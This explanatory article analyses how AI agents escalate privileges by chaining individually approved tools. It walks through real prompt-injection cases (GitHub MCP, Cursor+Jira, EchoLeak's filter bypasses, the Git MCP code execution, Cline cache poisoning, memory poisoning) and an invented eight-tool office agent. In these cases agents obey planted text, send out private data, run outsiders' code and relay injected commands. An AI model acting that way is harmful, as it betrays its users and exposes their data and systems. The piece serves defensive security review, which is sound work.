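# Privilege escalation through chains of individually safe tools in AI agents, and how to review combinations

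## How AI agents get tools, permissions and instructions

An office worker uses an AI agent that is allowed to read her files and send email. Her company's security reviewers approved both permissions. A stranger sends her a message that makes the agent email him the files.

An AI agent is a language model combined with software that turns some of the model's output into actions. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as reading a file or sending an email. An agent's toolset is all the tools available to it in one session. A chain is an ordered sequence of tool calls in which earlier results shape later calls, such as reading the inbox, reading files and then sending an email. A chain can escalate privileges without a stolen password or a faulty program.

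### How a model calls a tool

A developer gives the model each tool's name, a short description of what it does, and a list of its arguments. When the model's output includes a tool request, the surrounding application, not the model, runs the matching function and passes the result back.

*How tool use works*, from Anthropic's documentation for its Claude AI models, describes tool use as a loop. The application sends the model the user's message and a list of tools. The model replies with one or more structured tool requests. The application runs them, then sends the original messages again, along with the model's reply and the results. This repeats until the model stops requesting tools, usually because it has produced a final answer.

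Each round includes everything from the previous rounds, so the model can copy text from any earlier result into any argument of its next call. The system can therefore pass files to the email function even if the developer wrote no code to do so.

The loop also determines where a developer can step in. When the application executes a tool, the developer can inspect every request before the tool runs. Anthropic runs some other tools, including web search and web fetching, on its own servers, and several of those calls may run in a row before the application gets a response.

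### Where the tools come from

Many tools reach an agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to AI applications. The standard's previous revision, Model Context Protocol (2025), distinguishes between hosts (the AI applications), clients (the connectors inside a host) and servers (the services that supply context and tools). The software developer Simon Willison noted in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems* (2025) that most servers are programs people install and run on their own computers.

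A client sends a server one kind of request to list its tools and another to call a tool. The current specification, in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), describes the tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them based on the context and the user's prompts. It recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to deny a call.

One application can connect to several servers whose developers may not know of one another. The Model Context Protocol specification guarantees unique tool names only within a single server, so an application may end up with two different tools called "search" and have to tell them apart. More generally, the toolset comes together at the user's end, and possibly no one designed it as a whole.

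A server can also add or remove tools after approval and notify subscribed clients. Servers can attach annotations describing how a tool behaves, but clients must treat these as untrusted unless the server is trusted, and a reviewer who relies on them is trusting the tool's author.

The July 2026 revision made the protocol stateless, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). Servers no longer keep a protocol-level session that links one call to the next. A server that needs continuity, for example to maintain a shopping basket, returns an identifier called a handle, which the model includes in later calls. The link between calls in a chain therefore lies in the agent's context. An email server receives a recipient and a message body, but the request doesn't have to show that the body came from a confidential file two calls earlier.

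### One context for everybody's text

The context is the text that the model receives at each step. It contains the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions, the user's request and the results of earlier tool calls. Some of those results, such as emails and web pages, contain text that outsiders wrote.

The message format partly records where text came from. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the application returns a tool result in a message with the role "user", the same role that carries the user's own words, inside a block that marks it as a tool result. The mark does not prevent the model from following instructions in the block. Whether the model treats a sentence there as information or as an order depends on the model's behaviour, and the loop will run whatever call the model makes.

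In a prompt injection, an agent follows instructions planted in content it reads. Willison attributes the weakness to language models trusting anything that sends them "convincing sounding tokens" (tokens are the fragments of text that models process). The planted text can be in an email or on a web page. It can also be in a tool's description, which the model receives but many applications do not normally show to the user. Willison says the danger arises whenever someone gives tools to a model that may read untrusted text, whether or not they use MCP. In April 2025, he complained that the problem had been known for more than two and a half years and still had no convincing remedy.

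A model may ignore the text planted in an injection. If it follows the text, the attacker can do whatever the agent is permitted to do, so older ideas about privilege apply.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

A privilege is a right to do something on a computer system, and privilege escalation means gaining more privileges than the system's administrators intended. Typically, an attacker exploits a bug or a configuration mistake to give an ordinary account an administrator's rights or access to another user's data.

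The standard precaution is least privilege. In their 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder wrote that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They argued that mistakes and mishaps then do less harm. Privileged programs also have fewer possible interactions with one another, they wrote, which makes misuse less likely and leaves an investigator with fewer programs to audit. A chain of tools is one such interaction. But least privilege does not remove the problem for the office worker, whose agent needs both her files and her email to do its job.

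The classic case of a program misusing its authority without any broken access control predates language models. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy told a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers there could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare's engineers had also set up the compiler to collect usage statistics in a file called STAT, in a system directory called SYSX, so they gave it a licence to write in SYSX.

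The company's billing file, BILL, was also in SYSX. A customer learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for his debugging output. When the compiler tried to open the file, the operating system let it write because the compiler had a licence for the directory. The debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy considered the obvious fixes and found a problem with each. The compiler could refuse file names in other directories, but customers had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse names in SYSX, but someone with proper access might want a file there. It could refuse BILL, but that was not the only sensitive file in the directory. The code was correct until the engineers added the licence. To notice the problem, someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

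He attributed the problem to the compiler running "with authority stemming from two sources", the customer who started it and the licence. The compiler had no way to specify which authority it meant to use for a given write. A confused deputy is any program that has authority for one purpose and is led by someone else to use it for another.

Ambient authority makes such confusion possible. A program has ambient authority when it only has to name a thing and an operation, and the system applies whatever rights the program holds. Course slides from Purdue University define it as authority that is "automatically exercised, but not selected". *Paradigm Regained*, a 2003 paper on access control by Miller and Shapiro, uses two Unix commands to illustrate the alternative. The copy command `cp` receives two file names, so it must be able to open any file that its user might name. With its input and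 output redirected, `cat` receives two files that the user's shell has already opened, so it needs no other access for that job, although on ordinary systems it has much more.

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) connected the confused deputy with the separation of a resource's name from the authority to use it. Hardy's solution joined the two. The customer would give the compiler an unforgeable reference that both identified the output file and permitted writing to it, and the compiler would hold a separate reference for STAT. Security researchers call such a reference a capability. By contrast, the capability labels in the eight-tool example below are only tags that describe what a tool makes possible.

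An agent resembles Hardy's compiler, and Willison uses the same term, "confused deputy", for it. It works with the user's access to mail and files, and it takes direction from a context that contains both her request and the stranger's text. When it sends an email, the mail system checks whether the account may send email, but not whether the user or the stranger wanted the message sent. The advice on handles in the Model Context Protocol specification has the same limit. A handle there "is a name, not a capability", and the server should check the caller's authorization on every call. This stops a caller who guesses another user's handle, but here the caller is the user's own agent, so the check succeeds.

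An agent is harder to protect than the Tymshare compiler because a stranger's text in the agent's context can influence every argument of every later call, as well as which tool the agent calls. The Tymshare customer could influence the compiler through one argument, a file name, which the engineers could have replaced with a capability. Giving the agent a separate capability for each tool would not help much if its job requires all of them.

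### In what sense a chain is an escalation

If "privilege" means permission, the agent has not escalated its privileges. It used permissions it already had, to read the files and send email, and no access check failed.

Miller and Shapiro distinguish permission from authority. A permission is a direct right of access to an object. Authority covers all the effects a program may cause, either directly through its permissions or indirectly through permitted interactions with other programs. In their example, Alice has permission to read a password file and Bob does not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob gains the authority to read the file even though his permissions have not changed.

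In the office example, the agent is in Alice's position and the stranger is in Bob's. The chain puts private files in the stranger's mailbox, which no single permission granted. This is an escalation because it goes beyond what the reviewers approved, even though the system allows every step. Technically, the agent had this authority as soon as the tools were combined in one toolset, and the stranger's message only led the agent to use it.

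Miller and Shapiro consider it unclear whether Saltzer and Schroeder meant least permission or least authority by "least privilege", and they see "an enormous difference between the two". A reviewer can achieve least permission by limiting each tool to the permissions it needs, but the tools together may still give the agent far more authority than its job requires.

How much authority a toolset carries depends on what the reviewer assumes about the model. A limit calculated from permissions alone assumes that the model might pass any result to any tool. This limit is cautious, so it can show that an outcome is impossible or that it may be possible, but not that it will happen. A tighter limit also accounts for how components behave, such as a filter that blocks certain messages. Miller and Shapiro argue for including such security-enforcing programs, because an analysis that treats every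 component as hostile will reject safe designs. Their argument works well for a small filter whose code an engineer can read. It is much weaker for a language model's habit of refusing suspicious instructions, because a stranger can choose how those instructions are worded.

### An office agent with eight tools

One invented agent serves as the example from here on. It handles correspondence, looks up customers, arranges meetings and maintains a small software project. Each of its eight tools has passed a security review of its own, and each carries one or two capability labels:

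- **U**, an untrusted-content tool, brings in text an outsider may have written.
- **P**, a private-data tool, reads data that outsiders should not see.
- **S**, an outlet, can carry data to a place outsiders can read. Security papers call it a sink, hence the letter.
- **W**, a file-writing tool, changes stored files that later steps may use.
- **X**, an executing tool, runs code found in stored files.

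| Tool | What it does | Labels | Reason for the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_inbox` | Reads the user's email | U, P | Anyone can write to the address, and the correspondence is private |
| `read_files` | Reads the company's documents | P | The documents are internal |
| `query_customers` | Looks up customer records | P | The records are confidential |
| `fetch_page` | Downloads a web page | U, S | Anyone can publish a page, and a web address can carry data |
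| `send_email` | Sends a message | S | The recipient can be an outsider |
| `create_event` | Adds a calendar event | S | The event can invite outsiders |
| `write_file` | Creates or changes a stored file | W | Later steps may read or run the file |
| `run_tests` | Runs the software project's tests | X | The tests are code in stored files; they have no network access |

People are most likely to miss the S label on `fetch_page`, which appears only to read. To download a page, the agent must send the page's address to the site that hosts it. Whoever runs that site can read the address, including any private text that somebody has added to it.

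These labels are assumptions of the example, and a real office might need others. If outsiders could upload documents to the company's store, `read_files` would carry U as well as P, as would `query_customers` if the records included comments that customers had typed into a web form. `write_file` would be an outlet if it could save to a folder that the company shares with a supplier. `run_tests` would also be an outlet if it had network access, because the code it runs could send data anywhere. An email tool restricted to colleagues' addresses would lose its S, provided that no colleague's mailbox forwards messages outside the company.

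## How permitted calls combine into an action nobody permitted

The shortest harmful chain in the office agent needs only two of its eight tools: `read_inbox`, which brings in a stranger's text along with private correspondence, and `send_email`.

Chains like this one disclose data. Others run an outsider's code, destroy something, or leave a file or note that an agent treats as trustworthy in a later session.

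### Disclosure through a public issue

GitHub hosts software projects in repositories, which owners can make private or public. On a public repository, anyone with an account can post an issue, usually a bug report. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a demonstration in which such an issue led an agent to publish private data.

The security company's researchers used an account with one public repository and several private ones. They connected GitHub's official MCP server to Anthropic's Claude Desktop app and posted an issue with planted instructions on the public repository. Then, acting as the account's owner, they asked the agent to look at the open issues.

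Reading the issues brought the planted text into the agent's context. The agent then read from the private repositories, adding their contents to the same context. Finally, it opened a pull request, a proposed code change, on the public repository, where anyone could read it. The pull request contained the names of private projects, the owner's salary and a plan to move to South America. The three calls supplied U, P and S, all through a single server.

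Invariant Labs stresses that the server's code had no flaw and that GitHub alone could not fix the problem with a patch. The owner had permission to read the private code and to post on the public repository, so GitHub had no reason to refuse either call.

Several other safeguards could have stopped the chain. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each call by default, although Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. A credential limited to the public repository would have blocked the private read while still allowing the owner's request. Such limits are inconvenient for someone who moves between repositories all day, so Invariant Labs proposes that, once the agent has used one repository in a session, the software around it should block calls to any other.

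This rule addresses the combination, since a call can break it only because of an earlier call. It also blocks some legitimate work, such as updating a library and a program that depends on it in the same session. Invariant Labs' published version covers only repository calls, so it would not stop an agent from emailing the private code. The company makes the product that enforces the rule, and its claim that agents keep "full functionality" within their authorized boundaries is too generous.

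The three roles can also come from different places. Snyk Labs' *What is the “Cursor + Jira MCP 0-Click” vulnerability?* (2025) describes an attack, published by Marina Simakov of Zenity Labs, that involved Cursor, a code editor with an agent, and Jira, a system for tracking support requests. At some companies, an outsider can create a Jira ticket by emailing the support address. When a developer pointed the agent at a planted ticket, the agent read credentials from the developer's computer and sent them out in the URL of a web request. The ticket gave the credentials a harmless name, so telling the agent never to look for secrets might not have helped. The file and web tools were part of Cursor, so Snyk Labs' scanner, which then examined only servers that users had installed, would have missed the chain.

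### An outlet that was not a tool

Even a complete list of tools may leave out the channel through which data escapes. EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their organisation's mail, files and chats. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains how Ravia and his colleagues at Aim Labs found it.

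An outsider sent an employee an email. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve that email along with internal material. Text planted in the email led the model to include an image in its answer and put private data in the image's web address. The employee's browser then requested the image automatically, which sent the data out without the employee clicking anything or the model calling a tool for sending data.

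Microsoft already had defenses against parts of this attack. It filtered incoming text for injections, removed outside links from answers, and let the browser load images only from approved domains. The Aim Labs team got past the filter by wording the email as advice to its human recipient, and found a link format that the link removal missed. They then routed the image request through a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list, which forwarded it to an outside server. The Teams service was also a confused deputy, because Microsoft had approved it as a source of images and the outsider used that approval to get data out.

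According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished its patch in May. An academic case study, *EchoLeak* (2025), describes the flaw as the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a production AI system, though Microsoft confirmed, according to Ravia, that it had affected no customers.

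Closing the outlet works whether or not the model follows the planted text. In a statement quoted by the security company Checkmarx, Google says it uses a filter in its Gemini assistant that identifies images at external addresses and "will not render them". Microsoft (2025) lists "deterministic blocking of known data exfiltration methods" among its defences. These are fixed rules that do not depend on a model's judgement. They cover only methods that somebody has already thought of, and Microsoft had not closed this one before January 2025.

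The same gap could exist in the office. Suppose the reviewers remove `send_email`, `create_event` and `fetch_page`, so that no tool carries S. If the chat window loads images from any address, `read_inbox` alone still completes a disclosure chain, because it supplies both U and P, and the window's image requests can send the data out.

### Code execution through two servers

To run code on someone else's system through an agent, an outsider needs the agent to save text as a file and then run that file. The office agent can do this by bringing in the text with `fetch_page`, saving it among the project's tests with `write_file`, and running it with `run_tests`. It uses the last two tools in the same order whenever it does ordinary programming. The tests have no network access, so the outsider's code cannot send anything out directly, but its output returns to the agent's context, and the agent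 can pass it to `send_email`.

A security company found a real case involving Git, the version-control program on which GitHub is built. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* reports three bugs in that server, along with a chain that also needed a tool from somewhere else. The bugs were ordinary programming errors:

| Number | Error in the Git server | Effect | First version with the fix |
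|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-68143 | It could create a repository in any folder it could access | Other Git tools could then work on the files there | 2025.9.25 |
| CVE-2025-68145 | It ignored the limit to one configured repository | The agent could use other repositories on the computer | 2025.12.18 |
| CVE-2025-68144 | It passed arguments to Git without checking them | The agent could overwrite files | 2025.12.18 |

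With the Git server alone, planted text could lead an agent to delete files, or to turn a private folder into a repository and read its files into the context. The agent would still have needed a way to send those files off the computer.

Code execution required a tool that could write files. Settings stored in a file inside a Git repository can make Git run a command during routine operations. In Cyata's chain, the agent created a repository in a folder where it could write, used the file-writing tool to add the settings and a script, and then made an ordinary Git call, which ran the script as the settings specified. The file-writing tool, which could be Anthropic's Filesystem server or one built into a code editor, didn't need a bug. Code execution therefore depended on what else the user had installed, although Cyata thought most setups had at least one suitable tool. Cyata's claim that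 the flaws work "on any configuration out of the box" is true only of reading and deleting files.

Anthropic addressed the errors in the Git server by removing the repository-creating tool, because the server was meant to work only on existing repositories, and by adding checks on paths and arguments. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp-Server-Git package* also lists a later error in path checking, fixed in version 2026.1.14, so updating to 2025.12.18 is not enough.

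These patches break the chain Cyata built, but they do not make the combination safe in general. An agent that can change an existing repository's settings and then call Git there may still be able to run code. An operator could deny the file-writing tool access to Git's settings, or run Git where a hostile command could do little damage. Cyata advises operators to check which servers run together.

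Little of this appears in the official record. NIST's *CVE-2025-68143 Detail* describes how the server could create a repository anywhere but doesn't mention a file-writing tool, and it shows a severity score from GitHub of 6.5, or medium. Cyata's first report, in June 2025, covered only the missing path checks and the reading of files, and it was marked "informative" a day later. Anthropic reopened the case after a July report added file overwriting and code execution, though the timeline doesn't show which addition prompted this. "Each MCP server might look safe in isolation," Cyata said in a statement quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic's official Git MCP server had some worrying security flaws*. TechRadar reported no evidence that anyone had used the bugs in a real attack.

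### Destruction by reasonable steps

Some chains need neither an outsider's text nor an outlet. *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025), a study of attacks that spread harm across several tool calls, gives an example with a patent application. A user asks an agent to compress the document into an archive to save space, then to delete the original because the archive contains everything. Finally, the user says that the disk is nearly full and that archives are usually old downloads, and asks the agent to delete them all. The agent deletes them, including the last copy of the application.

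Each request makes sense given what came before. The agent can safely delete the original while the archive exists, or clear out archives while the originals exist. The damage depends on the order of the calls. If the user had asked the agent to clear out the archives first, then compress the document and delete the original, the same three calls would have left the document intact in the new archive.

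The last call specifies only a type of file. Nothing in it indicates that one of the archives is the only remaining copy of something important, so a person who approves calls one by one would see routine cleanup. To catch the problem, the software would have to look for another copy of each file's contents before deleting it. A simpler precaution is to keep deleted files recoverable for some weeks. This takes extra storage, and the agent could still carry out the whole chain, but somebody could restore the files.

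The office agent has no tool for deleting files, but `write_file` can replace their contents. In three `write_file` calls, the agent might copy a contract into a combined document, replace the original with a note pointing to that document, and later overwrite the combined document with a new version.

The user is the attacker in the patent example, but in the GitHub case an outsider steered the agent and the user was the victim. This affects which defences can work. Outsiders have no rights in the system, so anything they obtain through the agent is an escalation, and a defence can focus on the text they planted. Filtering outsiders' text does nothing against a user, whose requests are the instructions the agent is supposed to follow. Whether a user has escalated anything depends on the rights they already have. Someone who is already allowed to delete the patent application gains no authority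 by making an agent do it, but an employee without that permission does gain authority by using a shared agent that has it.

The agent could also make the same mistake without an attacker. Li and colleagues designed their example as an attack, but three honest requests on three different days would have the same result. A single instruction to free up disk space might too, if the agent chose these steps itself. An agent can also disclose data by accident. When sending a supplier a project summary, it might include internal prices from a document it has just read. In these cases there is no planted text to detect, so a defence has to look at the outcome by checking who will receive the data or whether another copy exists.

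### Chains that wait

An agent can also finish its work without visible harm but leave something behind that causes harm later. Cline, an open-source coding assistant, had this problem in the winter of 2025–26. On 21 December, its developers added an agent to sort the issues people posted on its GitHub repository. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) gives Cline's own account of what followed.

Anyone with a GitHub account could post an issue, and the agent could run commands on the temporary machine where it worked, so an outsider could use an issue's title to make the agent run code. The developers had limited the agent's GitHub permissions to reading the project's code and writing on issues, so this code could not change Cline directly. But the machine shared a cache, a store of downloaded components that saves time on later runs, with an automated job that published a new test version of Cline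 every night. Code running on the agent's machine could push the legitimate components out of the cache and put altered ones in their place. The nightly job, which had the credentials for publishing Cline, would then load the altered components.

The nightly job ran the components it found in the cache, as usual. It used no language model, so this step didn't require persuading one.

The security researcher Adnan Khan discovered the weakness and reported it on 1 January 2026. After more than five weeks without a useful reply, he published *Clinejection* on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent within half an hour. While replacing its publishing credentials, Cline deleted the wrong one and left an exposed one active. On 17 February someone used it to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program, which also installed another open-source program on users' computers. Cline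 published a corrected version about eight hours later. According to Rizwan, the release contained no malicious code and nobody took user data.

Khan found signs that someone had tampered with the cache between 31 January and 3 February. He considered the issue-sorting agent the most obvious way in but could not confirm it. The unauthorised release certainly happened and the route through the agent was open, but no public evidence proves that the attacker used it.

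Khan identified several places where Cline could have broken the chain. The agent could have sorted issues without being able to run commands or write files. If the publishing job had not used the cache, builds would have taken a few minutes longer, but tampering with the cache would have achieved nothing. Separate publishing accounts would also have helped, because the credentials for nightly versions could publish the main product too. Rizwan wrote that letting an agent run commands while it reads strangers' text is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". Cline has since stopped using the cache in jobs that handle publishing credentials and plans to give any future agent of this kind read-only access.

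An agent's memory can play the same role as Cline's cache. Many agents keep notes about a user's preferences and past decisions and load them at the start of each session. Cisco researchers showed how to corrupt these notes in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The user asked the agent to set up a project and approved installing its software packages. A script in one package then rewrote the agent's memory and settings for all the user's projects. When the researchers later asked where to store a secret key, the agent recommended putting it in the source code, where anyone with access to the code could read it.

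In version 2.1.50, Anthropic responded by removing user memories from the agent's system prompt, which holds the highest-priority instructions in its context. It also told Cisco that it trusts scripts running under the user's account and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install. This is the usual convention on personal computers. But the user had agreed to install packages for one project and had no reason to expect the advice in every other project to change.

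An attacker may not need a malicious package to corrupt an agent's memory. In experiments from *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a single email could lead an agent to store a false memory without telling the user and act on it in a later session. Some companies have already tried something similar as marketing. Microsoft (2026) found hidden instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on websites, telling the visitor's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft counted more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies, but this count doesn't show how many assistants complied.

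One agent can also pass planted text to another. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP*, a Russian news report, describes demonstrations by the security researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin. An agent that had read a planted instruction forwarded it as an ordinary task. The receiving agent carried it out because it came from a trusted internal agent, although it might have refused the same request from an outsider. Mohiuddin treats this as a separate class of attack, while another researcher, Markus Vervier, considers it a form of prompt injection. Either way, the receiving agent needs to check a forwarded request as carefully as one from outside.

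Dividing an agent's work between sessions therefore gives less protection than it seems to. Suppose the company splits the office agent's tools between two sessions to prevent disclosure. The morning session has `read_inbox` and `write_file`, so it can take notes on the correspondence but can't send anything out. The afternoon session has `read_files` and `send_email` but no tool labelled U, so neither session combines U, P and S. But if the morning session saves a stranger's instruction in its notes, the afternoon session will read it through `read_files` as part of an internal document. Once the morning session can save text from emails among the company's documents, `read_files` needs the label U as well as P.

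## Why approving tools one at a time misses the combination

Suppose reviewers carefully checked each of the office agent's eight tools. For `send_email`, they read the code to make sure that it sends the message it receives and does nothing else. They also confirmed that its scope covers only the user's own account, that its mail credential is stored securely and opens only the mail system, and that each call logs the time and recipient.

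The Model Context Protocol specification similarly requires servers that supply tools to validate inputs, control access, limit how often clients can call a tool, and sanitize outputs. Checks like these find real faults. For example, a reviewer who tested how Anthropic's Git server handled its arguments could have caught the bugs that Cyata reported.

When reviewers approve `send_email`, they confirm that the tool does what its description states, within the access it has. They don't consider where the text of the message comes from. Whether that text is confidential depends on the agent's other tools, which they don't review.

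### Two safe parts and an unsafe whole

Call a set of capabilities safe if an agent with only those capabilities cannot bring about a certain forbidden outcome. Suppose the outcome needs two capabilities, *a* and *b*, together. Then:

- {*a*} is safe, because *b* is missing.
- {*b*} is safe, because *a* is missing.
- {*a*, *b*} is unsafe.

The example shows that safe sets are not closed under union, meaning that merging two safe sets can produce an unsafe one. In the office, *a* is the stranger's text and private correspondence that `read_inbox` supplies, and *b* is the ability of `send_email` to reach outsiders. Spera (2026) gives the same counterexample for AI agents in *Safety is Non-Compositional* and acknowledges that the underlying mathematics is old.

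A tool-by-tool review gives each tool one verdict, and the office may then install any set of approved tools. The reviewers must either approve both `read_inbox` and `send_email`, which allows the unsafe pair, or refuse a tool that is harmless by itself. Reviewing either tool more carefully doesn't help, because the danger depends on whether both are in the same toolset, which inspecting one tool can't reveal.

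Closer inspection can still correct a tool's label. A reviewer who realises that `fetch_page` sends out the addresses it requests will mark it as an outlet. The reviewer then knows that the tool is dangerous if the agent also has access to private data, but doesn't know whether the agent will have that access.

Before approving an email tool, an experienced reviewer may ask what else the agent can do. The reviewer is then reviewing a combination of tools, and the approval holds only for the toolset they considered. With MCP, that toolset may grow after the review, because the user can connect another server later.

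A tool-by-tool review can catch some chains. Overwriting the last copy of a contract took three calls to `write_file` and no other tool, so a reviewer looking at `write_file` alone could have seen the danger and required the file store to keep earlier versions.

### Guarantees that fail when components are connected

Reviewers might try to avoid the problem by requiring a proof that each component leaks nothing. Computer scientists studied such guarantees in the 1980s under the name noninterference. A component satisfies noninterference if its secret inputs never affect its public outputs. For a component that makes unpredictable choices, one common version requires that the secret inputs not change the set of possible public outputs.

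McCullough (1988), in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, showed that components can each satisfy a security property and lose it when connected. In one example, two programs, A and B, each receive secret messages and send an unpredictable number of their own. When a signal stops both programs, each publishes "odd" or "even", according to the total number of secret messages it has sent and received. Alone, neither program reveals anything about what it received. Whatever came in, it might have sent one message more or one fewer, so both words remain possible.

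Now suppose everything A sends goes to B and everything B sends goes to A. A message between them adds one to both totals, but a secret message that reaches A from outside adds one only to A's. If A publishes "odd" and B publishes "even", an observer knows that at least one secret message came in from outside. Neither word alone would reveal this, because each program's total also includes the messages it sends.

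The example depends on feedback, where a component's output can influence its later input. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference survives composition without feedback. They also showed how to connect components with feedback so that noninterference still holds. An agent has feedback by design, because each tool's result enters the context from which the model writes the next call, possibly to the same tool.

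The difficulty also affects conditions that programmers use in practice. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld's *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems* examines a weaker form of noninterference that ignores what an observer can learn from whether a program keeps making progress. Tools such as Jif and SPARK Examiner enforce this form, but two programs that both satisfy it can still be insecure when they run side by side.

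The office agent's tools are far from satisfying noninterference, since `send_email` is meant to pass on whatever text it receives. For these tools, the counterexample with *a* and *b* is enough to show that approving them one at a time can miss a dangerous combination. The older result rules out the more ambitious approach of certifying every tool as free of leaks and then connecting the tools in any way.

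Some guarantees still hold when components are connected. In *Specifications for Multi-Level Security and a Hook-Up Property*, McCullough (1987) proposed a stronger condition that a system meets whenever all its parts do. But a stronger condition also rejects more components, and a tool-by-tool review faces the same trade-off.

### A strict review that works, and what it costs

A tool-by-tool review can be sound if it assumes the worst about every other tool. For example, reviewers could refuse every outlet, meaning every tool labeled S. No set of approved tools would then contain an S, so merging toolsets could not complete a disclosure. A rule that each toolset must lack at least one of U, P and S doesn't give this guarantee, because merging a toolset that lacks S with one that lacks P can supply all three.

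In the office, an outsider needs U, P and S to obtain private data, and U, W and X to run code. The price of a strict review depends on which labels it refuses:

| Labels refused | Tools lost, out of eight | Outsider's attacks prevented | Work the agent can no longer do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any label that could contribute to either attack | 8 | Both | All of it |
| S | 3 | Disclosure | Send email, arrange meetings, read web pages |
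| S and X | 4 | Both | The same, and run tests |
| U | 2 | Both | Read email and web pages |

The first row shows the result when each reviewer is strict but nobody coordinates. The reviewer of `read_files` assumes that some other tool can send data out, and the reviewer of `send_email` assumes that some other tool can read secrets. Both refuse, so the agent gets no tools.

Refusing U leaves an agent that can write to customers but can't read their replies, even though it looks like the least restrictive option. It also works only if outsiders' text stays out of the company's documents and customer records. It doesn't prevent accidents that need only P and S, such as an agent including internal prices in a message to a supplier.

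Refusing S also prevents such accidents if the reviewers have found every outlet. The EchoLeak attack sent data out through an image in the chat window, which a review of tools alone would not have covered. The reviewers must also make sure that no combination of approved tools creates a new outlet. `run_tests` meets this requirement only while it has no network access.

Reviewers can sometimes narrow a tool instead of refusing it. For example, restricting `send_email` to colleagues' addresses can remove its S. This may barely affect an agent that summarises internal documents for staff. But the office agent's job is to handle outside correspondence, so the restriction would defeat much of its purpose.

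### Tool annotations in MCP

MCP lets a server describe each tool with four yes-or-no hints. A March 2026 post on the Model Context Protocol blog lists their defaults and gives examples of how a client might use them:

| Hint | Default | What it states when true | Possible response by a client |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | False | The tool does not modify its environment | Skip the confirmation prompt |
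| `destructiveHint` | True | Its changes may destroy something | Show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | False | Repeating the same call is safe | Try again after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | True | It interacts with outside entities | Check the output for untrusted content |

If a server supplies no hints about a tool, the client should assume by default that the tool can change and destroy things, that repeating a call may be unsafe, and that the tool reaches the outside world. But many servers omit the hints, and clients differ in how strictly they apply these cautious defaults.

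The server's author writes the hints, so a malicious server can describe a tool that deletes files as read-only. When developers first discussed the feature, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, wondered how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. The developers compromised by calling everything a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it. The documentation for the protocol's TypeScript software kit, Model Context Protocol's *ToolAnnotationsSchema*, is stricter and tells clients never to base decisions about using a tool on hints from an untrusted server.

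Accurate hints would not solve the problem either, because a tool that leaves data unchanged can still disclose it. In the office example, `read_inbox` and `fetch_page` both qualify for `readOnlyHint: true`, since reading mail and downloading a page change nothing. If a client skips the prompt for any read-only tool from a trusted server, a stranger's email could lead the agent to read private correspondence and then request a web address that contains it, without the client ever asking the user for approval.

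The four hints also don't match the capabilities that matter for disclosure. None corresponds to P. *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (2026) points out that a tool marked as read-only and closed to the outside world could still read credentials from local files. `openWorldHint` covers both U and S, so it doesn't distinguish a tool that brings in strangers' text from one that sends data to strangers.

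Developers have proposed hints to fill these gaps. One, `egressHint`, would mark tools that can send data out of the system, according to Model Context Protocol (2026). SEP-1913, a broader proposal from GitHub and OpenAI employees, deals with trust and sensitivity. An early version, described in a discussion of Model Context Protocol's *SEP-1862*, attached a `sensitiveHint` and a `privateHint` to the results of calls. Under SEP-1913, a session's sensitivity could rise as the agent read more data but could never fall, so the marking would reflect earlier calls, which a fixed description of a tool cannot do.

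The Model Context Protocol revision of 28 July 2026 appears not to have adopted these ideas, since its list of key changes contains nothing about tool annotations. The hints are still optional, and clients must still distrust them by default. The protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, from April 2026, lists SEP-1913 as a draft, along with SEP-1984, a wider set of annotations. The interest group behind the charter can recommend changes but not make them.

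Even complete and honest hints would describe tools one at a time. The March blog post acknowledges, for example, that a tool that searches email "isn't safe or dangerous on its own". A client could use better hints to identify which capabilities are present in a session, but it would also need a rule about which capabilities may occur together.

### Confirmation prompts

Many applications ask the user to confirm a tool call before running it. The MCP specification recommends also showing the tool's inputs, so that the user can stop data from leaving. Before the office agent sends an email, the worker would see the recipient and the text. She might notice an unfamiliar address and stop the chain.

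A user approving a tool call would not see where its arguments came from. The approval prompt would look the same whether the agent took a supplier's address from her own request or from a stranger's email. A paragraph of figures may come from a public brochure or a confidential file. Some arguments would mean nothing to her, such as the handles that now link one call to another, which may look like random strings. Yet the announcement of the July revision by Model Context Protocol (2026) describes the model's ability to pass these handles between tools as an advantage.

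A user can judge a call in light of earlier approval prompts, which is impossible when tools are reviewed one at a time. But she often sees only part of the chain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that, with manual approval, Claude Code asks the user before it runs commands or modifies files. Reading a file doesn't modify it, so the step that brings private data into the context can pass without a prompt.

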